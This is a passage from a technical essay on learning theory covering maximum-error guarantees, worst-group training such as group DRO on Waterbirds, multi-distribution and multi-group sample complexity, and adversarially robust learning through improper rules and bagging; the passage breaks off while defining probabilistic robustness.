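Some classes contain no such spikes. If a polynomial in one variable has degree below $m$ and is zero at $m$ points, it is zero everywhere, so $m$ exact samples determine any polynomial of degree below $m$. Similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few nonzero terms, and for some *kernel spaces*, whose functions are built from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

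Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, prove a guarantee on the maximum error for analytic functions, which are smooth enough to have convergent power series. Their method is *compressed sensing*, which fits a polynomial while favouring solutions with few large coefficients. With high probability over $m$ random samples, its maximum error is at most

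$$C\exp(-\gamma s^{1/d})$$

where $s$ grows roughly as $\sqrt m$, and $C$ and $\gamma$ depend on the function and on $d$. They also prove that a neural network can have the same guarantee, provided that most of its weights are fixed in advance so that it imitates polynomials and training adjusts only the last layer. The guarantee then comes from what the designer knows about the target, and the network performs no better than the polynomials it imitates.

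A function that a network can represent easily may still be hard to learn from samples. Grohs and colleagues consider functions that a network with $n$ nonzero weights can approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha=10$, doubling the number of weights cuts the achievable error by a factor of 1,024. But with ten inputs and $m$ samples, no method can guarantee that the maximum error shrinks faster than $m^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes at least 1,024 times as many samples. For *operator learning*, where the input is itself a function, such as the initial temperature along a rod, they show that no method can guarantee that the maximum error shrinks like $m^{-\beta}$ for any $\beta>0$.

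In other problems, a limit on the maximum error requires a larger model even when the learner sees all the data. *Towards Establishing Guaranteed Error for Learned Database Operations* (Zeighami and Shahabi, 2024) studies models that predict where a key lies in a sorted list. For a million keys, $2^{32}$ possible values and a tolerated error of 100 positions, the paper's lower bound on model size is 98,000 bits if the limit applies to every query and about 7 bits if it applies to the average query. The 7-bit figure may be too low by a factor of roughly a thousand, so the true difference could be much smaller.

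### How hard real targets are

The lower bound is a worst-case result, showing that for every algorithm, at least one network in the class is this hard to learn. The function that describes a turbine blade may not resemble that network. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether typical targets are as hard to learn.

Their own experiments give a partial answer. They generated 40 target networks with one or three inputs and random coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5, then trained other networks on 100 to 100,000 samples of each. Across 8,640 training runs, maximum errors were clearly larger than average errors. In one case with 100 samples, the maximum error was 0.0027 while the average was 0.00024, because the target had spikes between the samples.

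So the spikes in the proof also occur in targets that nobody designed to be difficult. However, an error of 0.0027 is far from intractable, and three inputs are too few to show the explosive growth the theorem describes. With one input, the maximum error seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. The training method is probably the cause. A shortage of information can't explain it, since a grid with ten times as many points cuts the error bound tenfold.

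Adcock and Dexter had already found a similar weakness. They trained ReLU networks on a range of functions and compared them with polynomials fitted by compressed sensing, mostly by relative $L^2$ error. On a very smooth function of eight variables, the networks reached at most three correct digits, while the polynomials reached nearly eight. On a rougher function, the best networks had about a fifth of the polynomials' error. On a function of two or more variables that jumps from 0 to 1, the polynomials failed to converge and the networks reached at most two correct digits.

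Their plots also show spikes in trained networks. One network with 20 hidden layers of 200 neurons reached a mean squared error of $5\times10^{-7}$ on noiseless training data, a typical error of 0.0007, but still had a spike near $x=0.2334$. A version with 800 neurons per layer had spikes throughout the range. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the maximum error is small, even for a smooth target.

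Researchers can achieve much higher accuracy when they know the equation that the target satisfies. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) used physics-informed networks to find solutions of fluid equations in which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. The maximum *residual*, the amount by which the network's solution fails to satisfy the equation, was generally between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. For one equation it was about $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), extended this precision to solutions with steep gradients.

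These results are good evidence that an important target need not be a worst-case one. They are consistent with the lower bound because the researchers built mathematical knowledge of each problem into the network and its training. A small residual does not guarantee a small error, so mathematicians need a further, computer-assisted proof to show that a true solution lies close to the network's output. Such proofs currently require an accuracy of about $10^{-13}$.

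### Training for the maximum error

An engineer can also train a network to minimise its maximum error directly. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) does this by minimising a smooth approximation of the largest error on the samples. The method then searches globally for the input where the network is furthest from the true function, adds the input it finds to the training set, and repeats. With 100 initial samples and 50 added ones, the maximum relative errors for a pendulum model with three inputs were 2.8% for the angle and 5.7% for the velocity.

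Bemporad proves that the search comes within any chosen tolerance of the true maximum after enough evaluations, if the true function and the network both have finite Lipschitz constants. The proof doesn't give the number of evaluations needed, and the experiments allowed at most 2,000 per search. An even grid of 2,000 points has fewer than 13 values for each of the pendulum's three inputs, so the reported figures are better read as the largest errors found than as proven limits. The method also suits functions that are quick to evaluate. Fifty searches of 2,000 evaluations would take the turbine engineer up to 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years.

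If further runs are too expensive, a bound can instead widen with distance from the data. When $u$ changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance and the network by at most $\hat S$, the error at $x$ satisfies

$$e(x)\le e(x_i)+(S+\hat S)\,\|x-x_i\|$$

where $x_i$ is the nearest training point. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, develop tighter bounds of this kind for networks that combine ordinary layers with *splines*, curves made of polynomial pieces. In their experiments, the true error had exceeded the bounds of their earlier method in up to 8.2% of cases, and the new method removed these violations. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) derives related bounds from smoothness and sample coverage, and treats them as "analytical tools" rather than certificates that a user can verify.

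Any such bound is hard to use as a certificate because it depends on $S$, the limit on the simulator's slope. The engineer can compute a limit on the network's slope from its weights, but has to know $S$ from physics. From the runs alone, the engineer can only infer that $S$ is at least as large as the steepest slope between two of them, and a spike that they all missed would be steeper.

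## Good performance for every group or data source

Plain ERM often fails to produce a model that performs well in every group, or on the data from every hospital in a network, although the classical theory should be able to handle this requirement. Unlike a narrow spike, which can fall between all of an engineer's samples, a group that makes up a tenth of a hospital's patients will appear in any sizeable set of records. The error rate within such a group is also an average, so a sample can estimate it. The standard example of ERM's failure is a set of bird photographs.

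### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds to study *spurious correlations*, patterns that hold for most training examples but have nothing to do with the task. They pasted birds from one collection of photographs onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In about 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

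A model that ignored the bird and classified the background would be right on about 95% of the training images and wrong on all 56 of these. The images fall into four groups by bird and background, and researchers usually report accuracy in the worst group alongside the average. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERM had an average accuracy of 90.7% but only 64.9% in the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports a wider gap, 97.3% against 62.6%, using an average that weights each group by its share of the training data.

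### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which replaces the average loss with the largest of the group losses:

$$\min_{f\in F}\ \max_{g}\ \hat R_g(f)$$

Here $\hat R_g(f)$ is the average loss on the training examples from group $g$. A constraint on a group's risk needs a stated limit, whereas group DRO simply pushes the largest group loss as low as it will go. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with weights that add up to 1, and repeats three steps:

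1. Draw a training example from a random group $g$ and compute its loss.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights.
3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

Groups with high losses gain weight. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 1 and 0.2, then with $\eta=0.1$ the weights become 83% and 17% after 20 updates for each group. Training requires a group label for every example, but using the finished network does not.

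For a large network this accomplishes surprisingly little by itself. The network can fit every training image, so the loss approaches zero in all four groups and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helps much more when something stops the network from fitting everything, such as a heavy penalty on large weights or an early end to training. These are their accuracies on the worst group of test images:

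| Training on Waterbirds | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Heavy weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 98% in all six cases, so a developer looking only at the average would hardly have noticed a difference. The heavy penalty hurts ERM because it stops the network from fitting every image, and the average loss is lowest when the errors fall in the rare groups. Under that penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while group DRO classified 97.5%. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits used here for recognising blond hair, and few of them show blond men. With the standard settings, both methods had 41.1% accuracy in its worst group.

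Models also generalise worse on small groups. With the heavy penalty, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in test than in training for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. The margin in the finite-class bound likewise grows as the sample shrinks. For a million candidate models and 95% confidence, it is about 4.3 percentage points with 4,795 images and about 40 with 56. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant, much as structural risk minimisation adds a margin for each class of models. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

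### Simple rebalancing does about as well

A cheaper idea is to show the network each group equally often, with no weights that change during training. Another is to train by ERM and then retrain only the network's last layer on balanced data. Recent comparisons on Waterbirds put both about level with group DRO in the worst group:

| Method | Liu and colleagues | Jo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
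| ERM | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 90.6% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 89.3% | not tested |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 89.7% | 90.2% |

Each team was promoting its own method, so neither had an obvious reason to favour any of these four, but differences of two or three points on this benchmark mean little. Jo and colleagues point out that three species labelled "waterbird" are really landbirds, and correcting the labels raises group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested a network on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and its worst-group accuracy was only 85.6%. Several methods that use images with backgrounds score higher, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark.

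Rebalancing is less dependable elsewhere. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% for ERM, 64.8% for equal sampling and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal sampling seemed to overemphasise the rare group at the expense of the others. They also prove that for non-convex losses, there may be no fixed weights that lead to the model with the best worst-group performance, for the same reason that no fixed penalty selects certain trade-offs under a constraint.

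All of these methods need training examples in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water in the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 56.5% for group DRO, 56.4% for equal sampling and 46.4% for ERM. When every bird appears on its matching background, a classifier that recognises the background can fit the labels as well as one that recognises the bird. Liu and colleagues' own method reached 79.7% by using a pretrained vision-language model, a source of outside knowledge about the task, to direct the network's attention to the bird.

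The makeup of a group can also differ between training and test data. Jo and colleagues trained on a version of CelebA in which no blond men wore glasses, then tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 89.3% to 59.8%. Its loss for this group is an average over the blond men in the training data, so minimising it doesn't guarantee good performance on every subset of blond men, just as minimising the average loss over everyone doesn't guarantee good performance on every group.

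### A game against the hardest source

How much data does good performance in every group require? The theory is cleanest when the groups are separate sources, such as $k$ hospitals with patient distributions $P_1,\dots,P_k$ that want to share one model. *Multi-distribution learning* asks for a model $\hat f$ that satisfies, with high probability,

$$\max_{i}\ R_i(\hat f)\ \le\ \min_{f\in F}\ \max_{i}\ R_i(f)+\varepsilon$$

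where $R_i$ is the risk at hospital $i$. The benchmark is the best worst-case risk that a single model can achieve. This is a weak promise for hospitals with easy patients. If no model errs on fewer than 30% of patients at one hospital, the guarantee permits an error rate of 30% at all the others, even where 2% would be possible.

Uniform convergence extends directly to this problem. If the model class has VC dimension $d$, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records from each hospital are enough to make every model's empirical risk there accurate. The learner then picks the model whose largest empirical risk across the hospitals is smallest. This takes about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ records in total, as many as training a separate model for each hospital. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, note that a learner needs this many if the data is collected in advance, and ask whether one that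 can request records as it learns needs only about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$.

Later that year Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that it does, up to logarithmic factors, which matches an existing lower bound. Their algorithm treats the problem as a game. A learner picks models, and an adversary picks the mixture of hospitals on which the current model does worst. All hospitals start with equal weight, and each round goes as follows:

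1. The learner runs ERM on records from the hospitals, weighted by the adversary's current weights.
2. Fresh records from each hospital give an estimate of the new model's error there.
3. The adversary multiplies each hospital's weight by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{error}}$ and rescales.

The procedure closely resembles group DRO. It saves data because the learner requests records only where it needs them. To run ERM accurately on a mixture in which hospital $i$ has weight $w_i$, the learner needs about $w_i(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ records from that hospital. It keeps old records, so it requests more only when a weight rises well above its previous peak. The total for this step is therefore $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of all the hospitals' peak weights.

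The main technical step in the proof is to bound this sum of peaks. Zhang and colleagues show that it stays below a logarithmic factor, although it could in principle be as large as $k$ if the adversary put all its weight on each hospital in turn. The weights move too slowly for that, because raising one hospital's weight takes many rounds and the game lasts only about $\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

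For 50 hospitals and a class of VC dimension 100, $d+k$ is 150 and $dk$ is 5,000, so the saving in data is about 33-fold, ignoring constants. But the published algorithm runs for $20{,}000\ln(k/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is about 55 million for 50 hospitals, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, and every round takes at least one fresh record from each hospital. The theorem describes how the need for data grows with $d$ and $k$, but the algorithm is unusable for a hospital network without much smaller constants.

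### Why the output may be a mixture of models

The algorithm returns the models from all the rounds, rather than a single model from the class, and one of them is picked at random for each patient.

The learner in this game can pass over the best single model, just as the primal-dual algorithm kept switching between models A and B and never settled on C. Suppose that model D errs on none of the patients at hospital 1 and 30% at hospital 2, model E does the reverse, and model F errs on 16% at both. Either D or E has a weighted error of at most 15% whatever weights the adversary sets, so the learner never picks F. Choosing randomly between D and E for each patient gives an error rate of 15% at each hospital, slightly better than F.

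If the error rates were fully known, the network could simply use F, but learning a single model like F from data is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there are problems in which any method that must return one model from the class needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ records, so the saving from sampling on demand disappears. Choosing a model at random for each patient could give the same patient a different diagnosis on a second visit. Awasthi and colleagues mention that a majority vote over many models avoids random answers, but it usually lies outside the class too.

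### The cost of certifying each source

If some model in the class makes no errors at any hospital, about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ records are enough. But real diagnoses contain mistakes. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies *bounded label noise*, a case between perfect and arbitrary labels. Under this assumption, one model in the class gives the best answer for every patient at every hospital, and a recorded diagnosis contradicts it with probability at most $\eta < 1/2$.

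With one hospital and a fixed $\eta$ such as 1/4, ERM still needs only about $d/\varepsilon$ records, as in the noiseless case. One might expect $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ to be enough for $k$ hospitals, particularly as Hanashiro and colleagues let the learner return a different model for each. They prove that it is not. At $\eta=1/4$, every method needs at least of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}+k\cdot\min\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

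records. To see where the second term comes from, consider the natural way to pool data. The learner runs ERM on an equal mixture of all the hospitals and gets a model whose excess error, averaged over hospitals, is at most $\varepsilon$. The excess is then at most $2\varepsilon$ at half of the hospitals or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. Those hospitals can keep the model, and the learner repeats the procedure for the rest. After about $\log_2k$ rounds every hospital has a good model.

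However, the learner has to test whether the model suits each hospital. Without label noise, this takes only about $1/\varepsilon$ records per hospital, because a good model makes almost no errors. With noise of 1/4, even the best model disagrees with a quarter of the recorded diagnoses, so the learner has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 25% from one of, say, 26%. The observed rate has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points on 100 records and 0.43 points on 10,000, which is small enough to detect a one-point difference fairly reliably. With this noise, the test therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records per hospital.

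The learner can test a model with fewer records if it has a good model for that hospital to compare against. When it checks both models on the same records, label noise affects them equally wherever they agree, so only their disagreements matter, and about $1/\varepsilon$ records are enough. But learning the comparison model from the hospital's own records takes $d/\varepsilon$ records, and a hospital that already has a good model doesn't need the pooled one.

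Hanashiro and colleagues show that no method avoids this choice. Anyone who can learn a good model for every hospital can also test a given model at every hospital with only about $k/\varepsilon$ further records, so learning cannot need far fewer records than testing. Testing at one hospital also doesn't reduce the testing needed at the others, because the given model may fail at just one unknown hospital, and the tester has to examine all of them thoroughly to find it.

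For 50 hospitals, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a rich class with $d=1{,}000$, the hoped-for rate would be about 105,000 records, leaving out constants and logarithms throughout. Pooling with a test at each hospital takes about 600,000, and separate learning takes 5 million. For the linear rule on ten measurements, with $d=11$, separate learning takes only about 55,000, and pooling offers no significant saving. Even more records are needed if each model must come close to the lowest error possible at its own hospital and that error is unknown, because the lower bound then has an extra term of $k\sqrt d/\varepsilon$.

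This is consistent with the rate of $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ for arbitrary labels, which already contains a term of $k/\varepsilon^2$. Bounded noise reduces the number of samples needed for learning but not the number needed for certification.

### Many overlapping groups

Unlike hospitals, which are separate and easy to list, groups of patients overlap, and there may be far too many to list, for example if the requirement covers every combination of age, sex, clinic and medical history. The goal of *multi-group learning* is a single predictor that does nearly as well in each group as the best model for that group. This protects easy groups better than the benchmark for hospitals does, because a poor result in an easy group is no longer acceptable just because another group is hard.

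The best models for overlapping groups can contradict each other. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the hospital. Suppose a third of its patients are over 90 without diabetes, a third are over 90 with diabetes, and a third are younger diabetics. The disease affects half of the first group, two thirds of the second and none of the third. The class contains only two models, "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy". The first is the better model for patients over 90, because 7/12 of them are ill, and the second is better for diabetics, because only a third of them are.

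The better model among the over-90s is "ill", with an error rate of 41.7% against 58.3%, but among diabetics it is "healthy", with 33.3% against 66.7%. A rule that answers "ill" for everyone over 90 and "healthy" for everyone else errs on 41.7% of the over-90s and only 16.7% of diabetics. It satisfies both requirements, but it is not in the class. In general, a multi-group learner must be able to combine models in this way.

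One could divide the patients into cells with identical group membership and run ERM in each. With 20 overlapping groups there can be about a million cells, most with few records or none. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method does badly when there are many groups, while the error bounds for better methods grow only logarithmically with the number of groups.

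For families too large to list, Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, settles how much data the problem takes. Let $H$ be the class of models, with VC dimension $d_H$, and let $G$ be the family of groups, with VC dimension $d_G$. (A group is a yes-or-no function of the patient, so a family of groups has a VC dimension just as a class of classifiers does.) The guarantee is

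$$\Pr(x\in g)\cdot\big(R_g(\hat f)-R_g(h)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every group }g\text{ in }G\text{ and every model }h\text{ in }H$$

Okoroafor's algorithm achieves good performance for every group with about $(d_G+d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ records, up to logarithmic factors. If the family of groups includes the group of all patients and the complement of each of its groups, and $H$ includes both a model and its exact opposite, then no method can achieve this with fewer records, even with unlimited computing power.

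The algorithm is again a game between a learner and an opponent. The opponent looks for pairs of a group and a model where the model has beaten the learner on past patients in that group. The learner draws many pairs from the opponent's current distribution. For each new patient, it picks at random one of the drawn pairs whose group includes that patient and gives the answer of that pair's model. On average, the drawn pairs cannot beat the learner, whatever the true diagnosis, because the learner's answers are a random selection of theirs. Over many rounds, no pair in the family can gain much advantage. Averaging the rounds gives a randomised predictor, and Okoroafor also shows how to turn it into a fixed rule when the inputs have a natural order, as lists of numbers do.

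The remaining difficulty is computational, because the opponent must search over groups and models jointly. Unless P = NP, no fast general method can do this search using separate ERM solvers for the groups and for the models. If each patient belongs to a limited number of groups that one can list, an ordinary ERM solver for the models is enough.

### How small a group can be

This guarantee weakens for small groups, as a plain average does, because of the factor $\Pr(x\in g)$. The excess error within a group of probability $p$ can be as high as $\varepsilon/p$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a group that makes up 2% of patients, that is 50 percentage points. If the best model for the group errs on 10% of its members, the learned predictor may err on 60% of them and still meet the guarantee.

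The hospital can require an excess of at most 0.01 within every group that makes up at least 2% of patients. The same algorithm achieves this with $\varepsilon=0.0002$, but it then needs 2,500 times as many records. When the groups can be listed and each patient belongs to only a few of them, Okoroafor lowers that factor to 50. A factor of 50 is normal for a group this small, since the hospital has to collect 50 records on average to get one from a group of 2%.

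For finite families, the error bound can adapt to each group. According to Sun and colleagues, existing methods keep the excess error in a group of probability $p$ to the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|F|\,|G|)}{n\,p}}$$

where $|F|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of models and groups, and $np$ is the number of records to expect from the group. For a million models, a thousand groups and a million records, this is about 0.6 percentage points for a group that makes up half of all patients and 3.2 points for one that makes up 2%, leaving out constants. Sun and colleagues prove that the square root disappears for groups in which some model in the class gives the likelier diagnosis for every patient, and no patient's diagnosis is close to a coin toss. Their method does not need to know which groups these are.

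This faster rate is consistent with the number of records needed for certification under bounded noise. If $k$ groups of equal size do not overlap, each has probability $1/k$, and the faster rate requires about $k\ln(|F|\,|G|)/\varepsilon$ records, essentially as many as learning every group separately.

The theory of averages therefore extends to groups, provided that someone names the groups in advance and each is large enough to sample. For the first condition, it is enough to specify a family of groups with finite VC dimension. The size condition is stricter. For example, each possible patient could be a group of one. This family, which Ardeshir and colleagues use in a proof, has a VC dimension of only 1, so the weighted guarantee needs hardly more data than ordinary learning. But with continuous measurements each of these groups has probability zero, so every predictor satisfies the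 guarantee, including one that is wrong about every patient.

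## Staying correct when the input is altered

A group of patients with one exact set of measurements is too small to protect, but the hospital can ask that each patient's diagnosis stay correct when the measurements change slightly. Laboratory instruments are imprecise, and a diagnosis should not depend on the last digit of a reading. In other applications, somebody alters the input on purpose. Changes to an image that no person would notice can make a neural network assign it to a completely different category. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

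### The robust loss

Let $U(x)$ be the set of inputs that an allowed alteration can produce from $x$, including $x$ itself. The *robust loss* of a model on a patient is its worst loss over that set, and the *robust risk* is the expected robust loss:

$$R_U(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)}\ell(f(z),y)\Big]$$

With the 0–1 loss, the robust risk is the share of patients for whom at least one allowed alteration leads to a wrong answer. Suppose the test score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and patients at 0.5 or above have the disease. A threshold at 0.5 has zero risk. If an alteration can move the score by up to 0.02, the same rule fails for patients between 0.48 and 0.52, so its robust risk is 4%. No classifier can have a lower robust risk, because a healthy patient at 0.49 and an ill one at 0.51 can end up with the same altered score.

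The maximum in the formula covers only the neighbourhood of one patient, and the expectation still averages over patients. Uesato and colleagues therefore treat robust risk as a proxy for the worst loss over all inputs, which is always at least as large. A model with a robust risk of 1% can still be wrong about one patient in a hundred, even when no input is altered. But robust risk is much easier to work with than the worst loss, because the search for a bad input stays close to a known patient and, if the alterations are too small to change the diagnosis, the recorded diagnosis is correct throughout the neighbourhood.

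### A class that robust training cannot learn

The natural learning rule is *robust ERM*, which picks the model with the smallest average robust loss on the records. Developers approximate it by *adversarial training*, in which they look for a harmful alteration of each training example and train the network on the altered version.

If each patient's input can be altered in at most $k$ ways, the classical theory still applies. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, note that the VC dimension of the robust losses exceeds that of the class by a factor of only about $\log k$. With infinitely many alterations, this bound no longer limits the VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that uniform convergence can fail in this case even for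 a class of VC dimension 1.

The construction starts with $m$ patients who all have the disease and whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. The class contains one model for every subset of these patients. Each model predicts "ill" everywhere except at one special point near each patient in its subset, where it predicts "healthy". No two models share a special point, and none of these points is a patient's unaltered record. With three patients, there are eight models and twelve special points.

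To shatter two points, the class would need one model that answers "healthy" at both and another that answers "healthy" at only one. If both points belong to the same model, every model gives them the same answer, and if they belong to different models, no model answers "healthy" at both. The VC dimension is therefore 1. But each model's robust loss is 1 for exactly the patients in its subset, so the robust losses shatter all $m$ patients, and $m$ can be arbitrarily large.

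To show that learning fails, Montasser and colleagues take $3m$ such patients and keep only the models that fail on exactly $m$ of them. The hospital's population consists of $2m$ of these patients in equal proportions, and one model in the class is robust on all $2m$. After $m$ records, the hospital has seen at most $m$ different patients. If it picks a model that is robust on all of those, the model's $m$ failures are among the patients it has not seen. On average, at least half of these failures belong to the population, so the model fails on at least $m/2$ of the $2m$ patients, a robust risk of at least 1/4. A model that fails on recorded patients would be worse. For any rule that returns a model from the class, some such population makes the robust risk exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then join the classes for every $m$ into a single class of VC dimension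 1 for which no number of records is enough.

### Answering from outside the class

The hospital in this example can easily solve the problem by letting any three of the models vote. At most one model answers "healthy" at any given point, so the majority answers "ill" everywhere and is perfectly robust. The vote does not belong to the class. Learning theorists call a rule *improper* if it may return a model from outside the class, and *proper* if it may not. With several hospitals, a mixture of models reduced the amount of data needed, but here the task cannot be done at all without leaving the class.

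Montasser and colleagues proved that this works in general. For every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed alterations, some improper rule learns robustly. When some model in the class is perfectly robust, theirs proceeds as follows:

1. Run robust ERM on every small subset of the records, with a subset size proportional to the VC dimension.
2. List all allowed alterations of all records, and merge those that these models cannot tell apart, which leaves a finite list.
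3. Repeatedly pick a model that errs on less than a third of the list by weight, then raise the weights of the items it got wrong. (This procedure is known as *boosting*.)
4. Return the majority vote of the chosen models, which is right on the whole list.

The vote depends on only $k$ of the $n$ records, namely those that trained the chosen models. Given those $k$ records, the vote is a fixed model that the remaining records test. A union bound over the ways to choose them gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

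$$R_U(\hat f)\le\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}$$

For $k=200$, $n=100{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.3%. The argument does not require empirical robust risk to be close to true robust risk across the class. Its weakness is that $k$ can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

Two papers removed that weakness in 2026. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* independently proved that about $d/\varepsilon$ records are enough when some model in the class is perfectly robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved that about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records are enough in the agnostic setting. Up to constant factors, these are the rates for ordinary learning, and they hold whatever alterations are allowed.

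Both papers use *bagging*, which trains many models on random parts of the data and takes a vote. Montasser explains why a vote succeeds where a single model fails. Each robust ERM model may get some altered version of a new patient's data wrong, and an attacker who knows the model can look for that version. To defeat the vote, the attacker needs one alteration that fools half of the models, but the models tend to fail on different alterations.

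Hanneke and Shaeiri flip a coin for each record, run robust ERM on the records that come up heads, and take a vote over all possible outcomes of the flips. For the perfectly robust case, their proof is a short counting argument. They leave out each of $n$ patients in turn and suppose that the vote fails on the omitted patient in $q$ cases. For each of these $q$ patients, they fix one harmful alteration.

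For any given patient, at least a quarter of all the models are trained without that patient and err on the patient's alteration, so at least one model in sixteen errs on $q/5$ or more of the alterations. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce only about $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on $q$ fixed points, so a sizeable share of these models must have the same pattern. A model trained on a patient's record is right on every alteration of that record, so all the models with this pattern must have been trained without the same $q/5$ or more patients. At most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of the coin flips leave out all of those patients. Since this share shrinks exponentially in $q$ while the number of patterns grows only polynomially, $q$ cannot exceed $60d$. For $d=11$ and 100,000 records, the expected robust risk of the vote is at most about 0.66%.

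Robustness can still require more data on a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite a case with two bell-shaped clusters in $D$ dimensions, where a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy takes at least on the order of $\sqrt D/\log D$. Robustness also requires more computation. Nobody can train a model for each of $2^n$ outcomes, but a random selection of them is enough if its size is of the order of the *dual VC dimension*, the VC dimension when models and inputs swap roles. Montasser proves that, for some classes, a learner that can search the class only by running robust ERM needs this many runs, however many records it has. For linear rules, the dual VC dimension is about as large as the ordinary one. For an arbitrary class of VC dimension 11, it can be as high as 4,095, whereas three runs of plain ERM are enough for optimal learning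 when inputs are not altered.

### Learnability without uniform convergence

Robust learning belongs to a wider family of problems that Vapnik defined, in which the loss can be any function of a model and an example. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) showed that some problems in this family are learnable even though both uniform convergence and ERM fail.

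In their example, adapted to the hospital, the task is to find a typical patient profile from records with missing measurements. The loss is the distance between the profile and the patient, counting only the measurements on record. Suppose every measurement is really 0 for everyone, and each is missing half the time. If there are more than $2^n$ measurements, the probability that at least one is missing from all $n$ records is above 63%. A profile with a 1 for that measurement and 0 for the rest has zero empirical risk, but its true risk is 1/2. For 20 records, $2^n$ is about a million, and with infinitely many measurements such a profile exists at every sample size. A small change to the loss makes ERM certain to return a profile with a risk of at least 1/2, although the best risk is at most 0.01.

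We can fix this by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|h\|^2$ on the size of the profile $h$, which pushes the unseen measurement back to 0. The penalty makes the rule *stable*, meaning that replacing one record changes the loss on any patient by at most about $4L^2/(\lambda n)$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the profile. For $L=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and 100,000 records, this bound is 0.004. Uniform convergence still fails, because the bad profile's average loss on the records is still 1/2 lower than its expected loss on new patients, but the rule never chooses that profile. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem in this family is learnable within its class exactly when some stable rule comes close to minimising the empirical risk as the data grow.

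The robust example is harder in that no rule confined to the class succeeds, with or without a penalty. Both examples show that a failure of uniform convergence removes the usual proof that ERM works but leaves open whether another rule would work. Proving that a requirement cannot be learned takes an argument that covers every rule, like the comparison of two hospitals in the dose problem.

### Robust to most alterations

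A hospital worried about instrument noise may not need protection against the single worst alteration. *Probabilistic robustness* requires the model to be right on all but a share $\rho$ of the alterations, which come from a stated distribution. A patient then counts as a failure only if

$$\Pr_z\big(f(z)\ne y\big)>\rho$$

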